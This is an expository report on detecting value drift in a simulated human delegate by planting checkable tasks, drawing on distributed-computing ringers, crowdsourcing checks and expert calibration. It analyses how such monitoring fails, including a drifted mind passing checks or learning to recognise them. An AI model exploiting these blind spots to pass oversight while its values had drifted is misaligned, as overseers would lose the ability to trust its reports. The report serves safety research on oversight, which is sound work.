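# Using checkable tasks to detect value drift in a simulated person

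## Simulated delegates, value drift and the idea of planted checks

In several proposals for making advanced AI safe, the designers instruct the AI to act on whatever conclusions a person would reach after thinking for a very long time in good conditions, instead of giving it a written list of what people value. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this family of ideas "indirect normativity". The designers specify a method for finding out what is worth wanting and leave the answer to be worked out later.

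In most versions the person who does the thinking is a simulation, a computer model of one particular brain that is accurate enough to reason, remember and choose as that brain would. A simulation does not age, and on a fast enough computer it could live through centuries while a few days pass outside. After so much thought it might want things that the original person would find repugnant, and nobody outside could mark its answers wrong, because questions about what to value have no answer key. One possible safeguard is to mix questions that do have an answer key into the simulation's work and see how it does on them. It is far from obvious that doing well on them would be evidence about the simulation's values.

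A *value delegate* is a simulated copy of a person, given the job of deciding what that person should value or want. The *original* is the person who was copied, as they were at the moment of copying.

### Christiano's formalization

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave the most exact version of the idea in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), which states a goal for an AI in mathematical terms. Christiano claimed that this was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to something terrible if an AI pursued it with no further restrictions, but did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

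The construction has three parts. The first, H, is a mathematical description of one human brain. Christiano later explained, in a comment under *What is paul-boxing?*, that the 2012 method for obtaining H was to record a person's inputs and outputs and take the simplest model that fits the record. The second, T, is an idealised computer with unlimited speed and memory. H can use T to run anything, including simulations of other people and of minds quite unlike people. At the end the process returns a number, U, and the AI's only goal is to maximise U.

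The delegate's centuries of reflection end in a single number, but the delegate decides how to arrive at it. It can work out what a good world would be and make the number depend on how far the AI brings one about, so the delegate's conclusions about value become the AI's goal. It can even simulate the AI, watch it reason, and reward it accordingly.

Nobody has to run the simulation. The blog essay *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) compares U to the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is exactly defined and which mathematicians can prove things about, even though they can't compute it in practice. An AI would likewise reason about U without computing it. For example, it could conclude that torturing people would probably make U low, since people can already predict that a reflective human would disapprove.

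A reader of Christiano's shorter announcement, *Formalizing Value Extrapolation* (2012), imagined the delegate's position as being locked in a box for life with one moral question to answer, and predicted resentment, mental illness and perhaps a wrong answer given out of spite. Christiano disagreed because a sensible person with unlimited computing power would build pleasant surroundings and a community to work with before turning to the question. But Christiano granted that values might change in other ways. A person who finds an infinitely powerful computer on the desk will soon realise that the whole situation is hypothetical, and Christiano expected to think differently, after realising this, about how much people in hypothetical situations matter.

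The delegate in this small example is sane and has drawn a correct inference from its surroundings, but its moral views have changed because of where somebody put it.

Other readers raised further concerns. Early choices about the environment could shape later ones, so that small differences at the start lead to very different conclusions. A delegate with complete control over their environment could easily get absorbed in pleasure and put the problem off indefinitely. A delegate whose values have a large selfish part might direct the AI to benefit the simulated people and neglect the biological ones outside. One reader thought the job was too hard because the first person in the simulation would have to create a society, keep it productive, and prevent drift in everyone, including themselves, all at once.

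*Extrapolating Values Without Outsourcing*, a reply to Christiano from the same year, raised a more basic objection: the formalization makes precise how to hand the problem to simulated people but leaves the method of working out values unspecified. This is accurate, and Christiano would hardly deny it, since the scheme's appeal was that it passed the philosophy to someone with more time. But if the designers have no account of how to get from a person's present values to better ones, they have nothing to compare the delegate's progress with. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* makes a related point about the simulation's settings, which look like engineering choices but could alter the moral conclusions. One such setting is whether the simulated person gets hungry. Hunger makes people less charitable and worse at analysis, but the capacity to suffer may be part of what makes them care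 about others. Another is how long the simulation runs.

Christiano wrote in a later comment that the details of the proposal had changed a great deal since 2012. The part Christiano still considered important was "explicit" extrapolation, which means finding out what a person would conclude by looking at what they would actually do in a favourable environment. Any such scheme needs a value delegate, so it also has the problem of drift.

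### Ten theorems or ten thousand years

Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, had raised value drift as an objection to such plans. People kept replying that any attempt to design a safe AI involves a lot of thinking, and asking what could be wrong with letting an algorithm, or an algorithmic version of oneself, do it.

Armstrong responded that "more thinking" covers both solving specific problems and changing one's own values. It seems fairly safe to have ten copies of Armstrong each spend a subjective week on ten theorems and send back a proof or a counterexample for each. Having an AI do whatever a copy of Armstrong would have done after thinking about morality for ten thousand years would likely lead to value drift, and it is unclear what "a copy" or "thought" even means over that long a period.

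Most realistic uses would fall somewhere between these two. Armstrong would have preferred to sort them with a theory of human values, but without one suggested using common sense about the length of thought, the nature of the problem and the bandwidth of the output, meaning how much information the copy sends back. Armstrong did not develop these criteria further, so the reasons given here are this report's own. Small changes in values add up, and a copy that thinks for a week has less time to drift than one that thinks for a millennium. Working on a theorem gives a person little reason to reconsider what matters in life, whereas working on a moral question involves doing so. A bare "true" or "false" leaves a copy with altered aims hardly any room to influence its readers, while a thousand-page moral treatise leaves plenty.

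The second guide needs a qualification. One commenter on Armstrong's argument worried less about a copy that had spent ten thousand years thinking about a single problem than about one that had spent them living life generally. The exception was meta-ethics (the study of what moral claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true). If the copy had been working on that, the commenter would want its values to change somewhat, because a delegate that came back with exactly the same opinions would have wasted computing power.

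Wei Dai, who has written about the safety of human values, asked whether the copy could spend its first few years working out how to protect itself against later drift, so that nobody would need to solve the problem in advance. Wei Dai considered the social arrangement more urgent, because a person thinking alone for even a few years would probably go crazy, and a badly set up group could go wrong before its members learned how to repair it.

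Armstrong was not reassured, having found problems with these systems in the preceding years that other people had not expected. Anyone who had entered the simulation before those discoveries would presumably have been unprepared. Armstrong also expected to fail at keeping the same values with only the resources available inside, though the right social dynamics might help. Armstrong argued that everyone would notice the flaws in a proposal to lock AI safety researchers in a house without internet for ten years to see what they came up with, and that a simulation would probably be stranger than the house. Wei Dai agreed that such projects need careful planning but replied that the ordinary world may soon be so alien that a well-built virtual environment is the safer place to think. A third participant asked what the alternative was, since acting after less thought also has risks.

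These are reasonable points, and Wei Dai's first suggestion may well be part of any sensible plan, but it cannot assure the people outside that the delegate's values are stable. If the delegate reports after five years that it has found a way to keep them stable, it might be right, or its values might already have changed without its noticing. Armstrong's guides leave a similar gap. They help people decide which jobs to hand over, but they don't provide a way to check whether a particular delegate, three thousand years into a job, is still thinking as the original would wish.

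### Why nobody can mark the answers about value

The ten theorems are safe partly because they take only a week, but also because a proof can be checked without trusting whoever wrote it. A proof is a finite series of steps, each of which must follow from earlier ones by a stated rule, so a reader or a computer program can check them one at a time. If a copy of Armstrong went mad during the week but still returned a valid proof, the theorem would be true. The copy might add unwelcome remarks to the proof, which is why bandwidth matters. Proving a theorem is an example of a *bounded task*, which has a definite question, a limited time and an answer that someone can check.

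It is hard to check a delegate's answer to whether a world with many moderately happy people is better than one with a few extremely happy people. The original's own opinion cannot serve as the answer key, because the original wanted a delegate in case that opinion was mistaken or incomplete, so neither agreement nor disagreement with it shows whether the delegate has succeeded. The original could perhaps sometimes read the delegate's argument and judge it. But the argument may rest on centuries of earlier work, and a long and clever argument can persuade people of things that are false, so persuading the original does not show that the argument is good.

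The standard for a delegate's values has to allow for improvement, so *value drift* means a change in those values that the original person would not accept as an improvement if fully informed about how it came about. The cause matters because two delegates can reach the same conclusion in different ways. One might notice an inconsistency in the original's principles, while the other might change after two hundred years of loneliness. The original might accept the first change and reject the second, but the two are hard to tell apart in practice.

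A delegate can be more or less faithful to the original person in two ways. *Competence fidelity* is how far the delegate still reasons, remembers and solves problems as well as the original. *Value fidelity* is how far it still has the original's values, or values that developed from them through changes the original would accept. Outsiders want to know about value fidelity, but the bounded tasks they can set measure competence fidelity.

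### Three checks and the inference they share

A *planted task* is a task whose answer the checker already knows, mixed into the delegate's real work. The checker is the person, institution or program responsible for overseeing the delegate. If the delegate gets planted tasks wrong, its reasoning or effort has changed.

An *honesty probe* is a question the delegate may have a reason to lie about, and whose true answer the checker knows. For example, the checker might ask whether the delegate has given up on a line of work it was told to pursue, when the computer's logs show that it has. The probe tests whether the delegate will tell the truth when it is inconvenient, so a delegate that is excellent at mathematics could still fail.

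In the remaining check, the *known-answer prediction*, the checker asks the delegate to predict something already on record or soon to be observed, including what the original said. For example, the original could answer a hundred moral questions before being copied and seal the answers, and the checker could later ask the delegate what they were. This comes closer to testing values than a theorem does, but it still tests what the delegate knows about the original's values, and a person can know another's values very well without sharing them.

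All three checks rely on an inference from answers the checker can verify to answers the checker can't. The first step is that the delegate's checkable answers were right, so its reasoning, honesty or memory of the original was sound when it gave them. The second is that anything that could have corrupted its values would probably have damaged one of those too. The conclusion is that its values are probably uncorrupted, so its answers about value deserve trust. The second step, a claim about how minds change, is the doubtful one.

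Very little has been written on this exact scheme. Discussions of Christiano's proposal and Armstrong's objection identify the danger of drift but do not work out this kind of test for it. The arguments for and against planted checks therefore have to come from separate research on detecting bad work, on how people's abilities and values change, and on how language models behave.

Suppose a delegate receives 1,000 questions, of which 950 are about what to value and 50 are planted. The checker places the planted questions at random, and the delegate may know that some questions are planted but does not know which. A bare theorem would stand out among moral questions, so the planted tasks should look like steps that moral reasoning needs anyway, such as finding a contradiction in a set of principles or judging whether an argument is valid. Some of the 50 can be honesty probes and known-answer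 predictions. If the delegate works through the list at an even pace over Armstrong's ten thousand years, it answers one question every ten years and reaches a planted one about every two hundred years.

If isolation gradually wrecks the delegate's mind, so that it begins to contradict itself and lose track of arguments, it will probably fail some of the 50 planted questions eventually. But the delegate could instead stay lucid and come to believe that suffering does not matter and only the elegance of mathematical structures does. It might then answer all 50 planted questions correctly and still give 950 answers about value that would horrify the original person.

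## How planted tasks catch bad work

Supervisors who cannot inspect all of a worker's output sometimes hide tasks with known answers among the worker's assignments. This works well in several fields, and in computing we can calculate how well. Moral reflection differs from those fields in ways that matter for a value delegate, and a case where planted tasks work almost perfectly shows the differences most clearly.

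### Ringers

Around 2000, several projects split huge calculations into pieces and sent them over the internet to strangers' home computers. Some strangers expected payment, and it was hard to tell whether they had earned it. For example, a project might look for the one secret key that produced a coded message by giving each worker a million candidate keys to try. Nearly all the honest workers will report that they found nothing, and a worker who tried no keys can send the same report.

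Golle and Mironov (2001), in *Uncheatable Distributed Computations*, proposed planting known results for every worker to find. Their scheme suits functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Anyone can quickly compute the output for a given key, but the only practical way to find the key for a given output is to try keys until one fits. The supervisor picks, say, ten keys at random from the worker's million, computes their outputs, and lists them with the output whose key the project needs. The ten planted items are called ringers. The worker must send back every key that produces an output on the list, and the supervisor pays only if all ten planted keys come back.

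This requires ten computations from the supervisor, compared with the worker's million. A worker who tries only half the keys has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding all ten ringers, and one who tries 90% of the keys has about a 35% chance.

A worker who knows there are ten ringers can still stop after finding the tenth without risking the pay. With n ringers drawn uniformly at random, this worker completes on average n/(n + 1) of the work, or about 91% for ten ringers, because ten random points divide the million keys into eleven gaps of equal average length and the worker skips only the last gap. The approximation 1 − 1/n gives 90% for ten ringers, but for a single ringer it gives 0% instead of 50%.

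To remove the incentive to stop early, the supervisor can add bogus ringers, which are outputs that no key in the worker's share produces, and keep the number of genuine ones secret. A worker who has found ten ringers then can't tell whether any of the remaining keys produces an eleventh. Stopping saves a little effort but risks the whole fee. If the fee at least covers the cost of the full share, stopping loses on average whenever the chance of missing a ringer is larger than the fraction of work left.

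This method works only if the worker can't recognise a ringer, which is hard to arrange. *Hardening Functions for Large-Scale Distributed Computations* (Szajda, Lawson and Owen, 2003) compares two versions of the search for an encryption key. If the project has both a message and its coded form, the supervisor can make ringers by encoding the message with randomly chosen keys. If it has only the coded form, workers must return any key that decodes it into plausible text, so a ringer has to be a wrong key that gives plausible text. Finding such keys may take more computation than giving every task to two workers and comparing their results.

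A similar difficulty arises in the search for the shortest route through a list of cities. If a supervisor plants a route of length 100 and tells workers to report any route of that length, a worker who has already found many shorter routes will recognize it as planted. That worker could then return the planted routes and hold back the better ones. To make the ringers convincing, Szajda and colleagues suggested first giving a small fraction of the tasks to two workers each, then using the best results on which both agree as ringers for everyone else.

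The checker of a value delegate cannot do this with questions about value, which have no answer key.

Szajda and colleagues also thought it impractical to plant known results in sequential calculations, where each step starts from the result of the one before. Often the only way to verify the final result is to repeat the whole chain. They proposed instead to cut the chains into segments, use slightly more workers than tasks so that some segments go to two workers, and reshuffle the assignments after each segment. With five workers on four tasks, a worker has a 40% chance of being checked in each segment. This catches 92% of workers who cheat in each of five segments, but 40% of those who cheat only once. If a false result goes undetected, another worker builds on it.

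Long moral reflection also builds on itself, so a conclusion that a delegate reaches in year 6,000 may rest on a premise it adopted in year 3,000. A planted task in year 6,000 tests how well the delegate reasons at that point, but the delegate may be reasoning flawlessly from a premise that the original person would have rejected.

### How much fifty planted tasks can show

Ringers are designed to catch skipped work. A delegate is more likely to make mistakes than to skip questions, so the checker also needs to know how many planted tasks it takes to catch mistakes.

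Let e be the chance that the delegate fails any one planted task, and assume for now that its failures are independent of each other. It passes one task with probability 1 − e and all k tasks with probability (1 − e)^k. The chance that the checker sees at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − e)^k.

If the simulated person fails one task in ten, the chance that it passes all 50 planted tasks in the earlier example is 0.9^50, or about 0.005. The checker therefore has about a 99.5% chance of catching at least one failure. Lower failure rates are much harder to detect.

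| Chance of failing each task (e) | Chance of at least one failure in 50 tasks | Chance of at least one failure in 300 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.5% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 92.3% | over 99.9% |
| 2% | 63.6% | 99.8% |
| 1% | 39.5% | 95.1% |
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 25.9% |

These chances also apply to innocent mistakes. If the original person would get 1% of such tasks wrong on an ordinary day, a perfectly faithful delegate has a 39.5% chance of failing at least one of the 50. The checker should choose tasks that the original would almost never fail, or look for more failures than the original would have had.

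Now suppose the delegate passes all 50 planted tasks. Such a run with no failures is a *clean record*. It makes a failure rate of 10% hard to believe, because a delegate with that rate would pass all 50 only about once in 200 attempts. But a delegate with a failure rate of 2% would pass them all more than a third of the time. The conventional upper bound is the failure rate, e, at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − e)^50 = 0.05 gives e ≈ 0.058, so the 95% upper bound after 50 passes is about 6%. Dividing three by the number of passes gives a quick approximation of this bound.

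If the same rate applied to the 950 questions about value, the delegate could pass every planted task and still give about 55 bad answers. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 299 passes in a row, and lowering it to 0.1% takes nearly 3,000. A delegate that works for ten thousand years might have time for that many tasks, but somebody has to write and hide them.

The bigger reservation is about the assumption that the same failure rate applies to the other 950 answers. The calculation puts an upper bound on how often the delegate fails tasks like the planted ones. Whether it is also evidence about the other answers depends on how the two kinds of question are related, and adding more planted tasks won't settle that. Working out how much a clean record should raise the checker's confidence in the delegate's values takes a further calculation, which also requires an estimate of how likely drift was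 in the first place.

### Checkable questions about a matter of opinion

In *Crowdsourcing User Studies With Mechanical Turk*, Kittur, Chi and Suh (2008) put checkable questions directly before a question of judgement. They asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments, to rate the quality of 14 Wikipedia articles on a seven-point scale. They then compared these ratings with those that experienced Wikipedia administrators had given the same articles in an earlier study.

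In the first round, workers earned five cents for rating an article and describing how it could be improved. Of the 210 comments, 102 (48.6%) were useless, such as "None" or the same sentence pasted under every article. Workers finished 64 of the ratings in under a minute, which was probably too little time to read the article. Eight workers gave 73% of the suspect responses. The correlation between the workers' average ratings and the administrators' was 0.50, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

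The researchers then changed the task. Before rating an article, workers had to count its references, images and sections and supply four to six keywords summarising it. In this second round, only 7 of 277 responses (2.5%) were invalid. The median time per article rose from a minute and a half to just over four minutes, and the correlation with the administrators' ratings rose to 0.66.

The fall in junk responses is so large that it is hard to doubt. The rise in the correlation is weaker evidence, because with only 14 articles a difference between 0.50 and 0.66 could easily be chance. The two rounds used mostly separate sets of responses, gathered one after the other, and the researchers reworded the rating question when they added the counts. The experiment therefore can't isolate the effect of the checkable questions.

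Kittur and colleagues suggested several reasons for the improvement. Workers could tell from the checkable questions that somebody would look at their answers. The questions also made faking the job about as much work as doing it properly, and anyone who had counted the references and chosen keywords had already done much of the work needed for a fair rating. These questions were not hidden, so they worked mainly by deterring careless workers, whereas ringers work because they are hard to find without doing the job.

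A delegate's checker could borrow the last of these ideas by asking the delegate to list the premises of a moral argument and identify which ones the conclusion depends on before giving a verdict. A delegate that had grown bored or inattentive after eight hundred years would either have trouble with this or have to start paying attention.

Planted tasks would not reveal a delegate that pays attention but wants different things. The Mechanical Turk study has a small version of this problem. The researchers thought that the workers, being less expert, probably weighed different criteria than the administrators did. A conscientious worker who likes short articles with many pictures will count the references correctly, choose sensible keywords and then give a low rating to a long article that an administrator admires. That worker would pass the checks, because the only difference is one of taste.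 Kittur and colleagues could at least measure the remaining disagreement because they had the administrators' ratings, but nobody has equivalent ratings for a delegate's conclusions about value.

### Weighting experts by questions with known answers

Known answers can expose faults other than carelessness. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method, usually called the Classical Model, for determining which experts deserve more weight when they disagree about something nobody can yet measure, such as how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea level.

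Each expert answers the real questions and about ten seed questions from the same field. The analyst knows the answers to the seed questions, or soon will, but the expert does not. One seed question was how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef tested positive for salmonella in 2016 (the answer was 200). For every question, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure, chosen so that the true answer has a 5% chance of being below the low figure and a 5% chance of being above the high one.

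The analyst then gives each expert two scores. Statistical accuracy measures how well the expert's stated chances match what happened. If the truth falls outside an expert's 90% ranges on seven questions out of ten, the score is very low, because that would happen to a well-calibrated expert about nine times in a million. Informativeness measures how narrow the ranges are, since an expert can always be right by giving enormous ones. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, but experts whose statistical accuracy is below a cut-off get no weight. The final forecast is the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions.

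The answers to the real questions seldom arrive in time to test the forecasts, so researchers usually test the method on the seed questions. They calculate the weights from some of these and see how the weighted forecast does on the rest. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, calculated weights from 80% of the seed questions in each of 33 studies. In 26 of the studies, the weighted forecasts had a better combined score on the remaining 20% than forecasts that counted all experts equally. Chance alone would produce this result about one time in a thousand. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended the comparison to 49 studies, and the weighted forecasts did better in 42.

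The improvement came from narrower ranges. On the held-out questions, the weighted forecasts were much more informative than the equally weighted ones, though somewhat less statistically accurate, with an average accuracy score of 0.43 against 0.54.

Cooke and colleagues also tested whether luck alone explained the differences between experts. They randomly shuffled each panel's answers among its members 1,000 times. If luck explained the scores, the average accuracy of the real panel should have exceeded that of 95% of its shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025), which drew on an expanded collection of 107 panels, again described expert performance as persistent. This supports using planted tasks in general, because how well someone does on one set of questions is evidence about how well they will do on similar ones.

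Critics have questioned how strong the evidence is. Robert Clemen, who first asked whether the advantage would survive on new questions, left out one seed question at a time and found that weighting won in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng used the same approach and found a significant advantage in a set of 28 studies but none in a larger set of 40. Colson and Cooke replied that leaving out one question at a time is biased against weighting. Removing a question that an expert got badly wrong raises that expert's weight, and the forecast is then tested on that same question. This is a real flaw in the test, and Colson and Cooke also found large unexplained differences between Lin and Cheng's figures and those from the standard software. However, Cooke co-wrote both large studies that favour the method.

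Bolger and Rowe (2015), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, objected more generally that unequal weights are unlikely to bring much benefit because it is so hard to construct a reliable and valid measure of someone's expertise on the real subject. In a reply with the same title (2015), Cooke pointed out that their evaluation had not used the extensive public data on how experts perform. Those data do seem to show that unequal weights help on seed questions. They can't fully settle the worry about validity, because the held-out questions used to test the weights are also seed questions. Cooke and colleagues acknowledged that if the differences between experts come from something specific to the seed questions, the results might not carry over to the questions people want answered.

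An experiment with language models shows why the choice of seed questions matters. In *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, Zheng and Zhang (2026) used a version of Cooke's method to combine answers to a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. One trial mixed three real models with five artificial experts that were generally reliable but confidently wrong about economics. A majority vote got 72% of the economics questions right. Weights based on seed questions from all subjects raised this to 85%, and weights based only on economics seeds raised it to 89%. The economics seeds revealed that the artificial experts were unreliable on economics, while the experts kept their influence on subjects where they were reliable. Zheng and Zhang warned that the weights may not generalise if the seed questions don't resemble the real ones.

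If a delegate's judgement had gone wrong only on questions of value, the equivalent of the economics seeds would be value questions with known answers. Lacking those, the checker would have to use seeds from other subjects, in which the delegate may still be excellent.

Seed questions can also carry less information than their number suggests. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) examined three studies whose seed questions covered similar quantities in several regions and periods. A worldwide surge in political violence, for example, would push many of the true answers in the same direction, so an expert who failed to foresee it would miss many questions for a single reason. Calleo estimated that the 18 to 21 seed questions in these studies carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones, although the estimates varied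 with the assumptions about how the questions were related. Adding more questions of the same kind helps less and less. If every pair has a correlation of at least 0.25 in Calleo's model, no number of seed questions can carry more information than about 15 independent ones.

The detection formula has the same weakness because it assumes that failures are independent. Fifty planted logic problems may all test much the same ability. If they gave only as much information as 30 independent ones, roughly the proportion in Calleo's studies, passing all 50 would put the upper bound on the failure rate at 9.5% instead of 6%. A checker would do better with varied tasks than with many similar ones.

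### What a value question breaks

Planted tasks give good evidence about the rest of a worker's output under three conditions:

1. The same process produces the checked and the unchecked answers.
2. The worker cannot tell them apart.
3. The fault that the checker is looking for shows in the checked answers.

Ringers meet all of these conditions. The worker's computer runs the same function on every key, the planted keys look like any others until the computer tries them, and a worker who skips keys will probably miss some ringers. The Mechanical Turk questions were in plain view, but workers had to look at the article to answer them, and the fault in question was rating articles without looking at them. In Zheng and Zhang's experiment, seeds from the right subject revealed the fault.

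A value delegate only partly meets the requirement of a common process. It uses the same memory and reasoning to check a proof as to look for a contradiction in a moral theory. But several moral theories may be free of contradictions, and the delegate's choice among them also depends on what it cares about, which a logic problem doesn't test.

Planted tasks are hard to disguise, but the checker can take them from the steps of ordinary moral reasoning and write them in the same style as the real questions. The disguise might still fail over ten thousand years, and a delegate that learned to recognise the checks could take special care over them.

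Planted tasks can catch a fault only if it shows in the checked answers, and a question about values fails this requirement outright. If the lucid delegate that cares only about mathematical elegance reasons as well as before, its drift adds nothing to its chance of failing a planted task. In the detection formula, e is then zero, so the probability of detection is zero however many tasks are planted. Planted tasks can reveal drift only when its cause also damages something they test, and planting them carefully doesn't change how often that happens.

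## What a clean record shows about values

The detection formula starts from a known failure rate and gives the chance that the checker sees a failure. A checker who already has a clean record needs to work out from it how likely it is that the delegate's values have drifted. Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability on new evidence, can do this, but the checker has to estimate how likely drift was before the checks and how often drift would also have harmed the delegate's work.

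### Fifty passes, worked through

For illustration, suppose the checker thinks, before seeing any results, that there is a 20% chance the delegate's values have drifted. Suppose also that a faithful delegate fails each planted task 1% of the time, which gives it about a 60.5% chance of passing all 50. A delegate whose drift has also harmed its competence fails each task 10% of the time, so its chance of passing them all is about 0.5%.

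In a hypothetical group of 10,000 such delegates, 8,000 are faithful and 2,000 have drifted. About 4,840 of the faithful ones pass every planted task. If every drift harms competence, only about 10 of the drifted ones pass them all. The checker has one of these 4,850 clean records, so the chance that the delegate has drifted is now 10 in 4,850, or about 0.2%.

Now suppose that only half of the drifts harm competence. About 5 of the 1,000 drifted delegates with damaged competence pass everything, as do about 605 of the 1,000 with undamaged competence. Drifted delegates then account for 610 of the 5,450 clean records, or about 11%. If no drift harms competence, drifted delegates pass as often as faithful ones, and the chance that a delegate with a clean record has drifted stays at 20%.

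The *coupled share* is the share of possible value drifts, weighted by how likely each one is, that would also lower performance on the planted tasks. It was 100%, 50% and 0% in these three cases. More planted tasks can't make up for a low coupled share, because they weed out only the delegates with damaged competence. If the prior chance of drift is d and the coupled share is c, a clean record of any length leaves the chance of drift at or above

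d(1 − c) / (1 − dc).

With d = 0.2 and c = 0.5, this floor is 0.1/0.9, or 11.1%.

| Coupled share | Chance of drift after 50 passes | Floor, however many passes |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.2% | 0% |
| 90% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 11.2% | 11.1% |
| 0% | 20% | 20% |

With a coupled share of one half, ten passes lower the chance of drift from 20% to about 15%, and 50 lower it to 11.2%. The next 50 lower it by only a tenth of a percentage point. To get below 1%, the checker would need a coupled share above 96%. The lowest chance a clean record can reach also depends on the prior. If the checker started at 50% and half of drifts were coupled, no clean record could lower the chance below 33%.

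Failures can be much more informative than a clean record, which might provide little reassurance. If half of drifts are coupled and the delegate fails exactly four of the 50 tasks, the chance of drift rises to 94%. That figure is too high in practice because the example leaves out delegates that have become worse at reasoning but kept their values. Several failures would still give the checker good reason to stop and investigate.

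### Which causes of drift would show

Nobody has measured what share of value drift in a simulated person comes with worse performance on planted tasks. The checker can at least go through the likely causes of drift and consider whether each would also make the delegate worse at those tasks.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) expected a faithful simulation of a human brain to inherit the person's motivations, but warned that these could easily become corrupted during copying, or later while the simulation runs or is enhanced. Copying errors spread randomly over the whole brain would probably damage memory and reasoning along with values, but an error confined to the circuits that make other people's pain unpleasant might not affect logic at all.

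Isolation and madness would often show up in the task results too. But some people hold one fixed delusion and are otherwise lucid, so even madness doesn't guarantee a failed task.

Value drift caused by a persuasive but bad argument is harder to detect. Suppose the delegate makes a subtle mistake about personal identity and concludes that harming a person is acceptable if an exact copy survives. It could hold this belief for a thousand years and still find the errors in everyone else's arguments. A planted task would expose the problem only if it happened to require the same mistaken step.

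Group pressure could change the delegate's values while improving its work. Christiano expected a sensible delegate to build a community before turning to the question. Its members could check one another's proofs, but they could also gradually come to share a moral outlook that the original person would reject, with dissenters giving in because they are tired of arguing. The group would then do well on the planted tasks even though its values had drifted.

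A delegate's values can change without the delegate making any mistakes. Bostrom's example is somebody who doesn't particularly like children but decides to have a child, expecting to love this one for its own sake. Parents whose values change in this way don't become worse at arithmetic. The change may not be value drift, because the person expected it and accepted it. But a delegate's values could also change in a way the original would not have accepted, with just as little effect on its abilities.

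A clean record could even be slight evidence of drift, because the delegate may become a much better reasoner over ten thousand years while its values change. If every drifted delegate failed 0.1% of planted tasks and a faithful one still failed 1%, a clean record would raise the chance of drift from 20% to 28%. A faithful delegate would probably learn too, and if both improved equally, a clean record would not change the chance of drift. Either way, the checker should not treat an unusually brilliant record as extra evidence of faithful values.

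This list does not yield a figure, but it makes a coupled share near 100% hard to believe. The share depends on the tasks as well as on the delegate, so checkers can influence it. *Human decision processes are not well factored* (2023), an essay published by the AI safety company Conjecture, describes how people tend to deny evidence that threatens their political values, or give it extra scrutiny. A delegate that still reasons this way might reveal its new values when it answers factual questions that bear on them. For example, one that had stopped caring about animals might underestimate the evidence for pain in fish, but its work on a theorem about prime numbers would not reveal the change. Checkers could therefore raise the coupled share by planting factual questions on morally sensitive subjects, though they would need to know how the original answered such questions, because the original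 had biases too. However, a delegate that is comfortable with its new values may have no need to deny any facts, since it can accept that fish feel pain without caring about it.

### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* holds that competence and values can vary independently, so that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end, and a final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the axes of a graph, where a point can move along one without moving along the other.

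Bostrom drew some support for the orthogonality thesis from David Hume's view that beliefs can't move anyone to act without a desire, but the thesis doesn't depend on Hume being right. Even if there are moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully understood them, an agent could be very good at planning and prediction and still lack the ability to understand those facts.

The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a person who cares about pain in the ordinary way, except when it will fall on a future Tuesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but Bostrom answered that someone who held it need not be unintelligent. Such a person would book every painful operation for a Tuesday and could do so very efficiently. A delegate with an equally strange gap in its concern for others could do just as well on planted tasks.

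Bostrom allowed some exceptions. A very simple mind may not have enough memory to hold complicated goals, and an intelligent mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. A delegate that came to despise thinking would be an exception of the second kind, and planted tasks would probably detect it.

The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. Bostrom added in a footnote that a logically possible combination need not be easy to build in practice, and Yudkowsky likewise wrote in *Orthogonality Thesis* that arbitrarily intelligent agents with any kind of goal "can exist". A checker needs to know how often such combinations arise among minds that began as a particular human and changed through long reflection. Bostrom described human minds as a small, tight cluster among all possible minds. The thesis therefore defeats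 the argument that a mind this competent must have good values, but a checker could accept the thesis and still think the coupled share is 5%, or 95%.

*Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* discusses highly intelligent people whose ethics seem to depend little on their intelligence. Such examples show that intelligence and ethics can be separate in human brains. But selected examples don't show how often this happens, and they compare different people, whereas drift is a change in one person over time. Measured correlations between competence and values, in both people and language models, would be better evidence.

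Heylighen (2026) argued in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that knowledge and values are closely connected in minds like ours, because evolution built values into the way organisms think. For example, an animal's sense of taste makes it spit out a bitter berry before the poison can kill it. Many such reactions steer people towards what is relevant, so they don't have to consider everything they could think about or do. On this view, no separate part of the mind contains the values, and a mind that kept its knowledge apart from its values would have too many possibilities to consider.

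If this is right, a delegate that had lost most of its values might also get worse at ordinary problems, and planted tasks would show it. That is a real reason to expect some link between values and competence, but it is a weaker reason to expect competence to change with the smaller shifts in values that a checker has most reason to worry about. Heylighen also stressed that people have many conflicting values and that different ones take over in different situations. Someone may eat without restraint when hungry and remember their diet when they are not. A delegate could likewise keep every value the original had but gradually give beauty more weight and kindness less, while its sense of what is relevant to a proof might hardly change.

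### Why a drifted delegate still needs sound proofs

Within the limits of its ability, a delegate with altered values would usually still try to reason well. Bostrom argued that better reasoning and more information help agents achieve a wide range of final goals, so agents with very different goals have reason to want both. Yudkowsky gives the example of an alien who credibly offers a million dollars for every paperclip people make. People would find it no harder to work out how to make paperclips than how to make anything else, although hardly anyone cares about paperclips for their own sake.

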